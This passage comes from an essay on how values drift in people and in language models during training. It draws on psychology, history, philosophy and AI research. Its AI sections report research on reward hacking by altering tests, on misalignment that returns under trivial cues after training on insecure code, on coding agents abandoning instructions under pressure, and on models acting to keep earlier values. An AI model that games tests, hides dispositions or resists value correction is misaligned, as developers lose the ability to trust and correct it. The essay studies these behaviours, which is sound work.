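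Even a realistic planner has reasons to accept some changes. A robot facing shutdown would rather play five games of chess a day than none, so it might agree to the checkers. *Rational agents have universal drives* suggests that a very poor system might take payment for promoting a marketer's products, and that a defeated military system would accept new goals that preserved some of its old ones. Omohundro adds that an agent might deter attackers by giving itself a real desire for revenge and letting them see it. He also mentions two more unusual cases, in which storing the whole goal takes too much memory or the goal is about the content of the agent's stored goal. In all these cases the agent's present goals favour the change, so these cases fit the argument's logic but limit its conclusion.

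### Preferences that depend on approval

Steven Byrnes accepts the argument for planning agents that lack Approval Reward, and he expects powerful future AI to be that kind of agent. He thinks the argument describes people poorly, because they mostly want to have the desires their friends and idols would admire.

Approval Reward can favour either stability or change in a person's values, depending on what their role models admire. Suppose Ana wants to be a doctor at 18, and her role models admire openness to new paths. If she wants to be a teacher at 25, she can be as proud of having changed as she once was of her ambition. Approval Reward doesn't make her consider how many patients will go untreated. If her role models admired lifelong devotion to a calling instead, she would want to keep her ambition.

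This in effect rejects the fourth premise for many human desires. Ana is judging how it looks to want something, rather than judging the future by what she wants now. Byrnes adds that people's standards for a good change can themselves change. In his account, people accept this as long as the change seems good by the standards they hold at the time, so they welcome growth but object to brainwashing.

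Byrnes makes three exceptions. People also judge some desires by their results, so a doctor who wants her patients to recover has the planner's reason to go on caring about medicine. Approval also affects whom people admire. Someone who takes pride in dedication may come to admire dedicated people, whose imagined approval then rewards more dedication, and he thinks this can mildly lock a desire in. Finally, people want to impress particular people in the future. A student who looks forward to her grandmother seeing her graduate has a reason to make sure she doesn't lose interest in her degree.

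Byrnes's account explains why people tolerate changes in themselves that a planner would resist, but so does a lack of foresight. Someone who never considers that their values might change, like the ignorant agent in the table, will do nothing to protect them. To separate the two explanations, researchers could make sure people understand that one of their values might change, then ask whether they would take a pill that kept it the same for life. If Byrnes is right, their answers should depend heavily on whether their friends admire constancy or openness about that value. If the planning argument describes people well, the answers should depend mainly on how much they care about what the value achieves.

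### Admiration for going beyond the norm

Approval might also push values in one direction for generations. In a comment on *Reminder morality is unsolved*, Wei Dai, a writer on AI and philosophy, says he thinks competition for status drives human morality by default. People compete over some value, often one that matters to their group only by historical accident, and the competition magnifies it, sometimes to an absurd degree. They experience this as moral progress. His example is filial piety in China, which he says became increasingly extreme until people held up as a model someone who had cut off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent.

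The process depends on admiration being relative. If everyone visits their parents once a week, a weekly visit impresses nobody, so a person who wants to be admired visits twice. Once enough people do that, two visits become normal, and a person who wants to be admired has to visit three times.

A small model shows what could stop this. It is an illustration with invented figures, not a finding. Let x be the strictness of a norm. In each round, people who want to be admired go a little further than the norm, which adds 0.5. Following the norm also costs people sleep, food, comfort or other things they want by nature, and this base cost removes 0.1x:

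new x = x + 0.5 − 0.1x

| Round | Strictness with the base cost | Strictness without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 3.26 | 5 |
| 20 | 4.39 | 10 |
| 50 | 4.97 | 25 |

With the cost, strictness settles at 5, where admiration adds 0.5 and the cost removes the same amount (0.1 × 5). A norm that started at 8 would fall to 7.7 in the next round and keep falling towards 5. If the cost were half as large, strictness would settle at 10, and with no cost it would grow without limit.

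In this model, people's original preferences hold the norm back. Norms should therefore go furthest where they are easy to follow, or where the people who compete for admiration make others bear the hardship, as when parents win praise for the strictness of their children's fasting. The flesh in the broth may not contradict this prediction, though few norms could be harder to follow, because people can admire an act that hardly anyone imitates. So the most extreme example a culture praises may be a poor guide to how its members live.

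Dai supports his opinion with one historical example, but he would need evidence that such escalation is common. Shocking stories also survive better than stories of ordinary kindness, which makes past norms look more extreme than they were. Another objection is that status competition changes only the values people profess, while their real values are largely innate. The haircut example has the same problem. A son who makes the third visit only to outdo his brother still wants admiration, as he always did. But if he would go even when nobody could find out, his values have drifted.

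### When a society changes

Status competition could change values even in an otherwise unchanging society. Rigoli and Lennon propose a theory of how values change when the society itself does. They start from conditioned reinforcement, as in the rats that worked for a light. A society's laws, technology and economy determine which things precede food, pain or esteem, and so determine what its members learn to value. In medieval France, for example, the local lord punished serfs who disobeyed him, and serfs could come to value obedience for itself.

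People can learn this way without being rewarded or punished themselves. In a 1976 study that Rigoli and Lennon describe, some children only watched other children receive a reward after a visual cue. They later worked harder to see the cue than children who had seen neither the cue nor the reward, even though no reward followed. Rigoli and Lennon think that whole communities learn the same way from tales, myths and rumours, so a serf can learn from hearing about someone else's flogging.

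A group's values can change because of events it did not cause. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, and the surviving peasants could bargain harder with their landlords. According to some historians, peasants then came to crave freedom and often revolted. A group's values can also change because of circumstances it helped to create. Max Weber argued that Protestant merchants who valued thrift helped to create capitalism. Others have argued that capitalism then led the same class to want luxury goods and to praise innovation. If both arguments are right, the merchants' thrift helped to create the system that later weakened it.

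Imitation slows these changes down. Just after a society changes, most people still hold the old values, so anyone who copies the aims of the people around them will mostly copy the old ones. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that this happened in the English textile industry, where a few employers came to value efficiency while many others kept to guild traditions. Imitation could also preserve a taboo that no longer benefits anyone, if the taboo is easy to keep. Rigoli and Lennon think the delay is useful because it stops a group from abandoning values that have worked and keeps its members cooperating.

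Imitation can slow value drift or spread new values, depending on whom people copy. People more readily copy those they see as similar or prestigious. Rigoli and Lennon suggest that serfs mostly imitated other serfs, because nobles seemed too different, while in a society that regards everyone as equal, poor people may imitate the rich. If the rich are the first to adopt a new value, imitation will spread it. Copying the average person preserves a norm, while trying to outdo the most admired person produces Dai's escalation.

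The theory combines existing research without new tests, and its historical examples have simpler explanations. Peasants may have wanted freedom all along and demanded it only once labour was scarce and they had some chance of getting it. The textile employers may have wanted profit both before and after the new machines arrived. In both cases, people would have learned a new way to get what they already valued. To show that people's goals changed, a historian would need evidence that they kept pursuing the new goal when it no longer benefited them, such as peasants turning down a comfortable life in service to stay independent.

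### How much adults' values change

Studies that question the same people repeatedly can measure drift more directly, both as change in people's ratings and as change in their positions relative to one another. Suppose three people rate the importance of tradition at 2, 4 and 6, and ten years later at 3, 5 and 7. Each rating has risen by one point, but the correlation between the two sets is a perfect 1 because everyone moved by the same amount. A high correlation therefore shows that people kept their relative positions, but doesn't rule out a shift in everyone's ratings.

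Two interviews also aren't enough to tell drift from a passing mood. Someone who rates tradition at 3 and two years later at 5 may have changed, or may have been at about 4 all along. A third interview helps, because the answer should be closer to 5 than to 3 if the change was real and lasting, but no closer to either if the person was always at about 4.

The sociologists Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey applied this reasoning in 2020 to 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour from the General Social Survey, which had interviewed the same Americans three times over four years. The results fitted settled dispositions better than continual updating. Most changes in people's answers seemed to be temporary or due to imprecise measurement. Lasting changes were somewhat more common among younger people. The study supports the stability of adult values only indirectly, because it covers just four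 years and many of the questions concern opinions rather than ends.

Averages can also hide large changes in individuals. A reader of *Social drives 2*, one of Byrnes's essays, recalls being so emotional as a child that she screamed and cried over a documentary about Hitler. She now feels little for others, and thinks she learned to suppress her empathy because it was exhausting. Byrnes finds this plausible, and compares it to a park visitor who may pick up one piece of litter but will sit somewhere else if there is a dumpster's worth. If another person's distress hurts enough, shutting them out brings more relief than helping, and the avoidance then sustains itself as other learned avoidance does. This is one person's memory, though, and Byrnes wonders why, if the process is real, it doesn't happen to more people.

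The best-known study of lasting change followed women at Bennington College in Vermont, where the psychologist Theodore Newcomb taught in the 1930s. Most came from conservative families, but the college was liberal and so were its most admired students. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with about 15% of students in their last two years. Newcomb and his colleagues traced many of the women again around 1960 and in 1984. In the 1984 election they preferred the Democrat by about three to one, while other college-educated women of their age preferred the Republican by a similar margin.

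A few years among people who admired different things seem to have changed these women's politics for half a century. Votes reflect beliefs about the economy as well as goals, so some of the change may not be value drift. The women also tended to marry men and choose friends who shared their views, so for most of that time the people around them approved of their new values. The study therefore can't show how long those values would have lasted without that approval.

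## What training does to the values of language models

Researchers can save copies of a language model throughout its training and ask each copy the same questions, whereas Theodore Newcomb had to find the Bennington women again decades later to learn how their politics had changed. In these studies, a model's base preferences are its dispositions just before the training stage being studied. They aren't innate, since each stage starts with the model that the previous stage produced.

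### Examples, ratings and task rewards

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Developers then fine-tune it to imitate example answers. In the next stage, preference optimisation, people or another model compare pairs of answers to the same question, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some methods first train a reward model, a second network that learns to predict these comparisons and scores new answers. Many models also go through reinforcement learning with task rewards, such as a point for every program that passes its tests.

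These stages can reinforce conflicting behavior. Suppose a programmer asks a model to repair a program that fails a test. The example answers show honest repairs. The people who compare answers may be unable to check the code and so prefer whichever answer sounds more confident. The task reward depends only on the test, so a model that alters the test gets the same reward as one that repairs the program. A model trained in all three ways could learn to describe its work honestly and still cheat when only a test checks that work.

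Fine-tuning on examples involves no reward, so a value that a model learns at that stage is more like the aims people may adopt by watching others than like a rat's liking for a light that comes before food.

### Which stage sets a model's positions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, traced the positions that four small models took on political and moral topics. The models came from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and had 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each copy saved during training answered 550 questions five times, including one about whether to stop immigration. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or stayed neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and found 92% agreement with GPT-4o.

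Fine-tuning on examples changed the models' positions quickly. Training a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38, and the probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of this stage. Training the same model on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and answers, raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These changes matched the training data, since 72.3% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. Developers use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so nobody had chosen these positions.

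Bhatia and colleagues then applied preference optimisation to the fine-tuned models, using two popular datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three algorithms, PPO, DPO and SimPO. They report little or no further change, but their figures suggest that this slightly understates the change. Training on UltraFeedback made answers about climate change more supportive by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, which is more than Alpaca had shifted answers about immigration. On abortion, though, no stance moved by more than 0.13.

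They explain the stability by what the comparisons contain. In most pairs, the preferred and the rejected answer take the same position and differ in length, tone or style. A standard result shows why that matters. If training rewards a model but penalises it for moving away from its starting point, the best attainable outcome is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model supports a policy in 60% of its answers, stays neutral in 30% and opposes it in 10% (the figures are invented).

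| Training | Supports | Neutral | Opposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Every position earns the same | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Opposing earns 1 more, β = 1 | 0.51 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Opposing earns 1 more, β = 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.86 |

If the reward does not depend on which position the model takes, the model keeps its old mixture of positions however long training lasts. If the reward is higher for one position, the strength of the penalty determines how far the model moves towards it.

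To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had a larger model write one supporting and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then trained models to prefer one side. With PPO, which includes the penalty, support for immigration still changed by no more than 0.02, though weakening the penalty allowed larger shifts. With DPO, support rose by 0.53 when the preferred answers supported immigration. When the preferred answers opposed it, the model moved only partway towards opposition, which did not become its main position. Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's positions, but the usual datasets provide little signal for such changes.

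Some evidence suggests that the same holds for much larger models. In an informal update in 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind fine-tuned versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pretraining, using examples and no reinforcement learning. On tests of harmful requests, moral dilemmas and cheating at programming, these models behaved much like the released versions. The team had expected a larger difference, and warns that the result may not apply to other companies' models or to later versions of Gemini.

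In its next update, Google DeepMind reports that deleting examples of a bad disposition from fine-tuning data is often surprisingly ineffective at removing the disposition from the model. A model can evidently acquire a disposition from the data without copying it from examples that display it.

### What the starting model leaves behind

A model may also keep dispositions from before fine-tuning. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, studied the conflict between honesty and kindness. In one of their scenarios, someone has baked a cake and asks what the speaker thought of it. The model learns the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and chooses what the speaker would say from eight phrases. Murthy and colleagues then worked backwards from many such choices to the weights in a formula that psychologists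 had developed for people:

total = w₁ × information + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × impression

Here "impression" measures how well a phrase conveys the mix of honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to be known for. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to call a one-star cake "not amazing", which is a compromise like Ana's restaurant B.

Murthy and colleagues trained eight models, one for each combination of two starting models (Qwen and Llama), two preference datasets and two algorithms. The weights the models gave to different values shifted most in the first quarter of preference optimisation. Training on UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, led models to give more weight to information, while training on HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness, led them to give more weight to kindness. But Qwen gave information more weight than Llama did whichever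 dataset and algorithm were used, and the two didn't converge during training.

These shifts during preference optimisation seem to conflict with the stability that Bhatia and colleagues found. The two results may differ because the responses compared in preference data differ in qualities like tactful phrasing, but not in views on abortion. Both starting models in Murthy's study had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions, so the lasting difference between them could come from that fine-tuning as well as from pretraining.

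Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traced a similar difference further back. They had ten leading reward models, each built on either Llama or Google's Gemma, score single words as answers to 54 prompts, such as one asking for the greatest thing ever. Reward models built on Llama gave relatively higher scores to words about achievement, such as "success" and "skills", while those built on Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the pattern reversed. In one pair that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons, the Llama version gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version to variants of "Love".

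Llama and Gemma already differed in the probabilities they assigned to these words after pretraining alone. When Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models on identical comparisons, the gap narrowed early on but stopped closing about a third of the way through. Removing most of it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. A pair of reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons still showed a striking gap, perhaps because their training method preserves more of the original model.

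Developers intend a reward model to stand in for the people who compared the answers. Marklund and colleagues showed that a reward function learned from human choices can reward a means as if it were an end, and Christian found that a reward model can also contain preferences that none of the people comparing answers expressed. Christian's result comes from one-word answers, which are a narrow test, and the difference was of medium size.

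### When a reward teaches more than its task

Task rewards can change a model's behaviour well beyond the task. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied reward hacking, in which a model gets the reward without doing what the developers wanted, for example by altering a test. They found that models that learned to reward hack during reinforcement learning similar to Anthropic's own also began to misbehave in other ways. When the researchers told the model during training that reward hacking was allowed, the other misbehaviour fell substantially.

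The usual explanation is that permission changes what cheating implies about the model's character. Cheating against the developers' wishes fits a dishonest character, so training that strengthens the cheating may also strengthen that character's other traits. An honest character could also cheat when given permission, just as an honest person can bluff at poker.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) whether such remedies remove the broader misbehaviour or hide it. They fine-tuned models on examples of bad conduct, such as code with undisclosed security flaws, and applied a remedy. Then they asked the models everyday questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without cues that resembled the training data. Another model judged whether the answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways absent from the training data.

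| Training | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, questions with cues |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code mixed with 10% ordinary chat | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 ordinary chats | near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4o, 20% poisonous fish recipes mixed with 80% safe recipes without fish | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three questions about fish or the sea |
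| GPT-4.1, insecure code that users had requested for teaching | near zero | 7.1% |

The cues could be trivial. In the first two cases, the researchers asked the model to format its answer as Python code.

Prompts that presented the conduct as expected worked in a similar way. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", which makes bad code unsurprising. The model later behaved well without an instruction, but it gave misaligned answers again under harmless ones such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". They also trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions when instructed to. When they later repeated that exact instruction, about 22% of its answers were misaligned if the false answers in training had come from another model, and about 12% if they had come from GPT-4.1 itself. Training a model on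 its own answers is closer to reinforcement learning, so Anthropic's remedy may leave less misalignment than the worst cases here. But MacDiarmid and colleagues had themselves found that a model given further training on human feedback misbehaved in some contexts but not others.

These results fit shard theory, since the models' behavior depended on the situation. The researchers also did the opposite of the test suggested for Ana's expenses form. They restored familiar cues instead of removing them, and the old behavior returned. Most of the rates are low and the experiments are artificial, but a model that passes an ordinary test may still have the disposition the test was meant to detect.

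In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked whether good conduct can spread in the same way. They replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, and kept the usual rewards for the rest. They compared this model with one trained for the same amount on the usual rewards alone.

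The model with the added rewards did better on 44 of 53 other tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on 3. In a stricter version of the experiment, where all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. On one of these, which used impossible programming tasks, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40.

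The reward mattered, not just the conversations. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of good traits, the number of representative tests that improved significantly fell from seven of ten to none.

This is the closest result in language models to Rigoli's speculation about "respecting tradition", in which someone abstracts a general value from several rewarded practices. A reward for careful health advice seems to have taught the model something that also applies to programming. The model may have come to value honesty, learned to play the role of a conscientious professional, or become better at recognising when a grader will check for honesty. Giving it conflicting beliefs about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did with o3, would help to rule out the last possibility.

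### Preferences that nobody wrote down

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for values in finished models without starting from any particular reward. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They then checked whether each model's choices could be explained by a single set of scores for the outcomes.

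In their statistical model, each outcome has an average score μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistency. The probability of choosing x over y is

P = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 0.5, the model should choose x 92% of the time. If both spreads are 1, that falls to 76%.

The scores fitted larger models better, and larger models had fewer circular preferences like those that kept Omohundro's driver moving from city to city. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed such a circle. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models' answers matched their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

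Some of the preferences were ones that no developer would have specified. From GPT-4o's choices, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. They got this figure by fitting a curve to the scores for different numbers of lives:

score = a × ln(number of lives) + b

If a is the same for both countries, the exchange rate is e raised to the power of the difference in b divided by a. If the two values of b differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is about 1.26 to 1 when a is 1 and 10 to 1 when a is 0.1. A slight preference between two nationalities can therefore make a model appear to value one ten times as much as the other if the model responds only weakly to the number of lives. The calculation reveals an inconsistency worth knowing about, but it doesn't show that the model would sacrifice ten people for one.

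Critics also object that a model's preferences change with the wording of the question. Christian and colleagues note that researchers disagree about how stable these preferences are. Mazeika and colleagues dealt with one form of the problem by presenting each pair of outcomes in both orders and combining the answers. This keeps a habit of choosing the first option from looking like a preference, but it also hides the habit, because a model that always picks the first option will appear indifferent between the two outcomes. Even if a model answers one form of question consistently, it may rank the outcomes differently when asked in another form, or not follow that ranking when it acts.

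Pretraining is the most likely explanation for the consistency. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models from different companies had increasingly similar preferences, which they attribute to overlapping training data. GPT-4o also discounted future money along a curve like Ainslie's. A model could learn this human pattern from human writing without being rewarded for it.

Larger models also gave lower scores to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models resist such changes. Other researchers have found that models sometimes act to keep their earlier values during further training.

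### Instructions that conflict with a learned value

Testing how agents act under an instruction provides a different kind of evidence from asking them to state their preferences. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents a series of twelve tasks and an instruction that favoured one value over another. The pairs of values were usefulness and privacy, convenience and security, and efficiency and security. In some experiments, they also pressured the agents to break the instruction. They ran each experiment ten times per agent.

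Agents generally abandoned instructions that went against security or privacy more readily than instructions that protected them. When told to put efficiency ahead of security, GPT-5 mini under pressure obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it broke the instruction in every run. It rarely broke the opposite instruction. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same asymmetry in the other two pairs of values but little change with efficiency and security. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception because it gave up privacy for usefulness under pressure.

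Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents drift away from instructions that oppose their strongly held values. But they use the direction of the drift to measure which values an agent holds strongly, so the explanation partly assumes what it is meant to explain. To test it, an independent measure of the agent's values, such as its choices between outcomes, would have to predict the direction in advance. Some of the violations that occurred without pressure looked like mistakes in following the instruction. And an agent may protect users' data because it infers that its employer would want that, rather than because it values protecting the data for its own sake.

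These agents had finished training before the experiments began. Any change between the first task and the ninth was a response to accumulating text and would presumably disappear in a new session. It is closer to Ana's behaviour changing with her surroundings than to value drift.

### A new value, a new manner or a new role

The Llama model that became neutral on immigration may have learned only to answer cautiously, since much of WildChat consists of answers from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. It may instead have learned to play an assistant that has no politics, or it may have come to rank immigration policies differently. Bhatia and colleagues define a model's value on a topic as its average position across answers, so they count all of these changes as value drift.

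Two further tests could distinguish between them. Researchers could make the model choose between two policies in a setting where it can't stay neutral, then repeat the choice after giving the model a different role, such as a town planner's. They would compare each choice with the one made by a copy of the model saved before the training.

| What the training changed | Forced choice as an assistant | Forced choice in a different role |
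|---|---|---|
| Manner of answering | As before training | As before training |
| Role | Different | As before training |
| Value | Different | Different |

The second role must leave the choice open, since a model told to play a campaigner against immigration will oppose immigration whatever its own values are. The model must also not believe that the questioner favours one policy, because it might then choose that policy to please them.

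Existing results suggest that a language model's priorities depend heavily on the role it is given. When Murthy and colleagues told models from several companies to be informative or to make someone feel good, the weights the models gave to these goals shifted much more than people's do under the same instructions. A person who agrees to be tactful for an evening still has their own priorities, which limit how far they go. A model's priorities may depend more on its role than a person's do. If they depended on it completely, the question of what the model values apart from any role would have no answer.

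Jagadeesh and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's dispositions can survive a change of role. They told models to act as a medical adviser who gives bad guidance. On five health tests, the average score fell from 0.40 to 0.14 for the model trained with the usual rewards, but only from 0.46 to 0.34 for the model trained with the added rewards. Both models responded about equally to an instruction to give careful guidance, so the added rewards had not simply made the model ignore instructions.

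Jagadeesh and colleagues also fine-tuned models to give bad medical advice. Afterward, the score of a model trained with the added rewards fell by 0.08 on a general test of misalignment, while the score of a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning fell by 0.36. They point out that this comparison can't separate the effect of the added rewards from that of reinforcement learning in general.

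If training produced a single general value, such as honesty, models that did well on one test of good conduct should tend to do well on others. Across a range of OpenAI models, the average correlation between such tests was only 0.11. This is higher than chance would produce, and some groups of tests were more closely related, but it suggests that a good score on one test is a weak predictor of a good score on another.

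A model's internal activity provides evidence that doesn't depend on its answers. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that when a model is fine-tuned on a narrow subject, researchers can identify the subject from changes in the model's internal activity. Mazeika and colleagues could predict a model's preference scores from its internal activity, and more accurately in larger models. Neither result shows whether a model holds a value or is only playing a role, because a model playing a role would also have to represent the subject and its character's preferences. The maze agent's cheese channels raised a similar difficulty. Researchers would learn more by altering the activity that predicts a preference and checking whether the model's choices change together across different tasks and roles.

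## Which of the conflicting preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which Alice tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later asks it to order fast food. The assistant can't honour both requests. A doctor has the same problem when a patient refuses a treatment that they had asked for in advance. The assistant could obey either request, or it could soothe Alice's worries about her health until she no longer minded what she ate.

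A friend, doctor or assistant might serve the preferences a person had first, the ones they endorse, the ones they would have if they knew more, or the ones they acquired in an acceptable way. These preferences differ in two cases that philosophers have argued over for decades.

### Huck's conscience and the Russian's promise

In Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, a white boy travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As Jim gets close to freedom, Huck's conscience torments him for wronging Jim's owner, and he sets off to report Jim. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. When two slave hunters ask Huck whether the man on his raft is black or white, he says "He's white", and despises himself for being weak. In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, Bennett (1974) interprets this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality that Huck learned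 from his society. Huck can give reasons for turning Jim in but none for protecting him, and just feels sick at the thought of betraying him.

The other case comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A young Russian with socialist ideals will inherit large estates in a few years, and he plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, and tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks for her consent, and she refuses. According to *Parfit and the Russians* (Beck, 1989), Parfit approved of her refusal.

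Both cases can mislead, because most readers want Jim to be free and many would like the peasants to have the land. Jim also has a claim to his freedom whatever Huck prefers. Reversing each case is one way to separate these views from the question of which preference should count. In a reversed version of Parfit's, a young nobleman makes his wife promise never to let him give his land away, then becomes a socialist at fifty. Anyone who sides with the younger man in Parfit's version and the older man in this one is judging what the man wants, not which self wants it. In an example of Bennett's that reverses Huck's case, a sick child clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. Out of sympathy she wants to hold on to him, but most people would say she should follow her principles.

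### The preferences that came first

The case for original preferences has three premises:

1. A preference should count if it is the person's own.
2. A preference that other people instilled through praise, punishment or custom is not the person's own.
3. Original preferences did not come from other people.

This argument seems to favour Huck's sympathy over his conscience. Twain saw the episode similarly. Holton, in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn*, quotes notes from 1895 in which Twain describes a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". Twain added that people can train a conscience to approve of anything if they start early enough.

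The second premise is too strong, because other people teach us most of what we are glad to value. The argument also doesn't explain why an innate preference should have authority, since nobody chooses their innate drives. *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She places no value at all on doing so, and a friend would have no reason to help her do it even if the urge were innate.

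Huck's society influences his sympathy too. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points out that when Jim talks of rescuing his enslaved children, Huck feels sorry for the man who owns them, whom he has never met, and shows no sympathy for the children. Later, Huck helps Tom Sawyer prolong Jim's captivity as a game, and is pleased when Jim damages his teeth on a piece of candlestick the boys hid in his food. Holton gives these late chapters little weight because they seem to abandon careful portrayal of Huck's psychology. But Huck's concern for the slave owner appears in the same chapter as his lie to the slave hunters.

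The Russian's original preferences depend on the starting date. He presumably acquired his socialism, so his preferences at 25 would include it but his preferences at birth would not. Choosing 25 would need a justification, such as that he had thought carefully about his ideals by then. The ideals would then get their authority from that justification, not from having come earlier.

### The preferences a person stands behind

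Harry Frankfurt argues that the unwilling addict identifies with his desire to abstain because he wants that desire to win, so a doctor might serve that desire rather than the craving. Watson asks why a desire should gain authority by being about another desire. A second-order desire is still a desire, so adding it to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". The addict might not care whether his second-order desire wins, and a third-order desire would raise the same question. Frankfurt had anticipated this objection and answered that a person can commit to a desire so decisively that no further questions arise. Watson calls this arbitrary because it amounts to refusing to consider desires of a higher order.

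Watson instead distinguishes wanting from valuing. A person's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, when calm and not deceiving themselves, as part of a good and defensible life. Ana wants her desire to diet to win because she first judges that dieting is worth the trouble. The diet gets its authority from that judgement, and the second-order desire follows from it. Her appetite still has some worth. Watson notes that people value eating partly because they get hungry, and would feel they had lost something if tasteless capsules replaced their meals.

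Watson also denies that every moral feeling expresses a value. Someone brought up to think that divorce is always wrong may feel guilty about leaving a marriage while seeing no reason to stay in it. Such a feeling has no more authority than hunger. Ana's friend could therefore ask whether she still thinks the diet is worthwhile or only feels guilty when she breaks it.

The distinction doesn't help when upbringing has shaped the person's judgement as well as their feelings. In Bennett's interpretation, Huck sincerely judges that he ought to turn Jim in, so by Watson's standard he values turning Jim in. If Steven Byrnes is right that people mostly endorse desires that their friends and idols would admire, this problem is common. Serving endorsed preferences would then often mean serving whatever a person's social circle rewards.

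Holton doubts that Huck has made up his mind. In the version that Twain read aloud to audiences, Huck adds that he couldn't tell whether he was doing right or wrong. If he is undecided, he has no settled judgement for a friend to serve. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder think instead that Huck responds to good moral reasons without realising it. Holton finds this implausible because Huck knows that he and Jim trust each other, which should give him some sense that protecting Jim is good.

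Bennett thinks people should check their principles against their sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, who rejected the principle that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country after his experiences in the First World War. But Bennett doesn't think sympathy should always override principle. He thinks the Allies were right to fight the Second World War, despite many incidents that could have turned a sympathetic person into a pacifist.

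This check works only for people who have the relevant sympathies. Bennett believed that Heinrich Himmler, who oversaw the Nazi death camps, felt sympathy for his victims, overrode it and suffered stomach pains as a result. Holton replies that Himmler discussed these pains in letters in 1928, long before the killings. Holton adds that in the speech Bennett quotes, Himmler limits real decency to people "of our own blood". If Holton is right, Himmler had no sympathy for his victims to check his principles against.

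Endorsement doesn't settle the Russian's case either, because at 25 he endorses giving the land away and at 50 he endorses keeping it. In *Later selves and moral principles* (1973), Parfit resolved the conflict by treating personal identity over time as a matter of degree. A man who has changed enough can be treated as a later self, distinct from the earlier one. The wife made her promise to the earlier self, so the later self cannot release her from it.

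Beck objects that Parfit also says a promise cannot bind anyone except the self who makes it. If the older man is a different self, then the younger man gave away an inheritance that wasn't his to give. The wife may also have become a later self over the twenty years, and then the promise would no longer bind her. Beck adds that the husband hasn't lost all his memories, traits and projects along with his socialism, so he keeps some right to release her. If identity is a matter of degree, a compromise such as giving away part of the land seems easier to justify than doing everything the younger man wanted.

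### What a better-informed person would want

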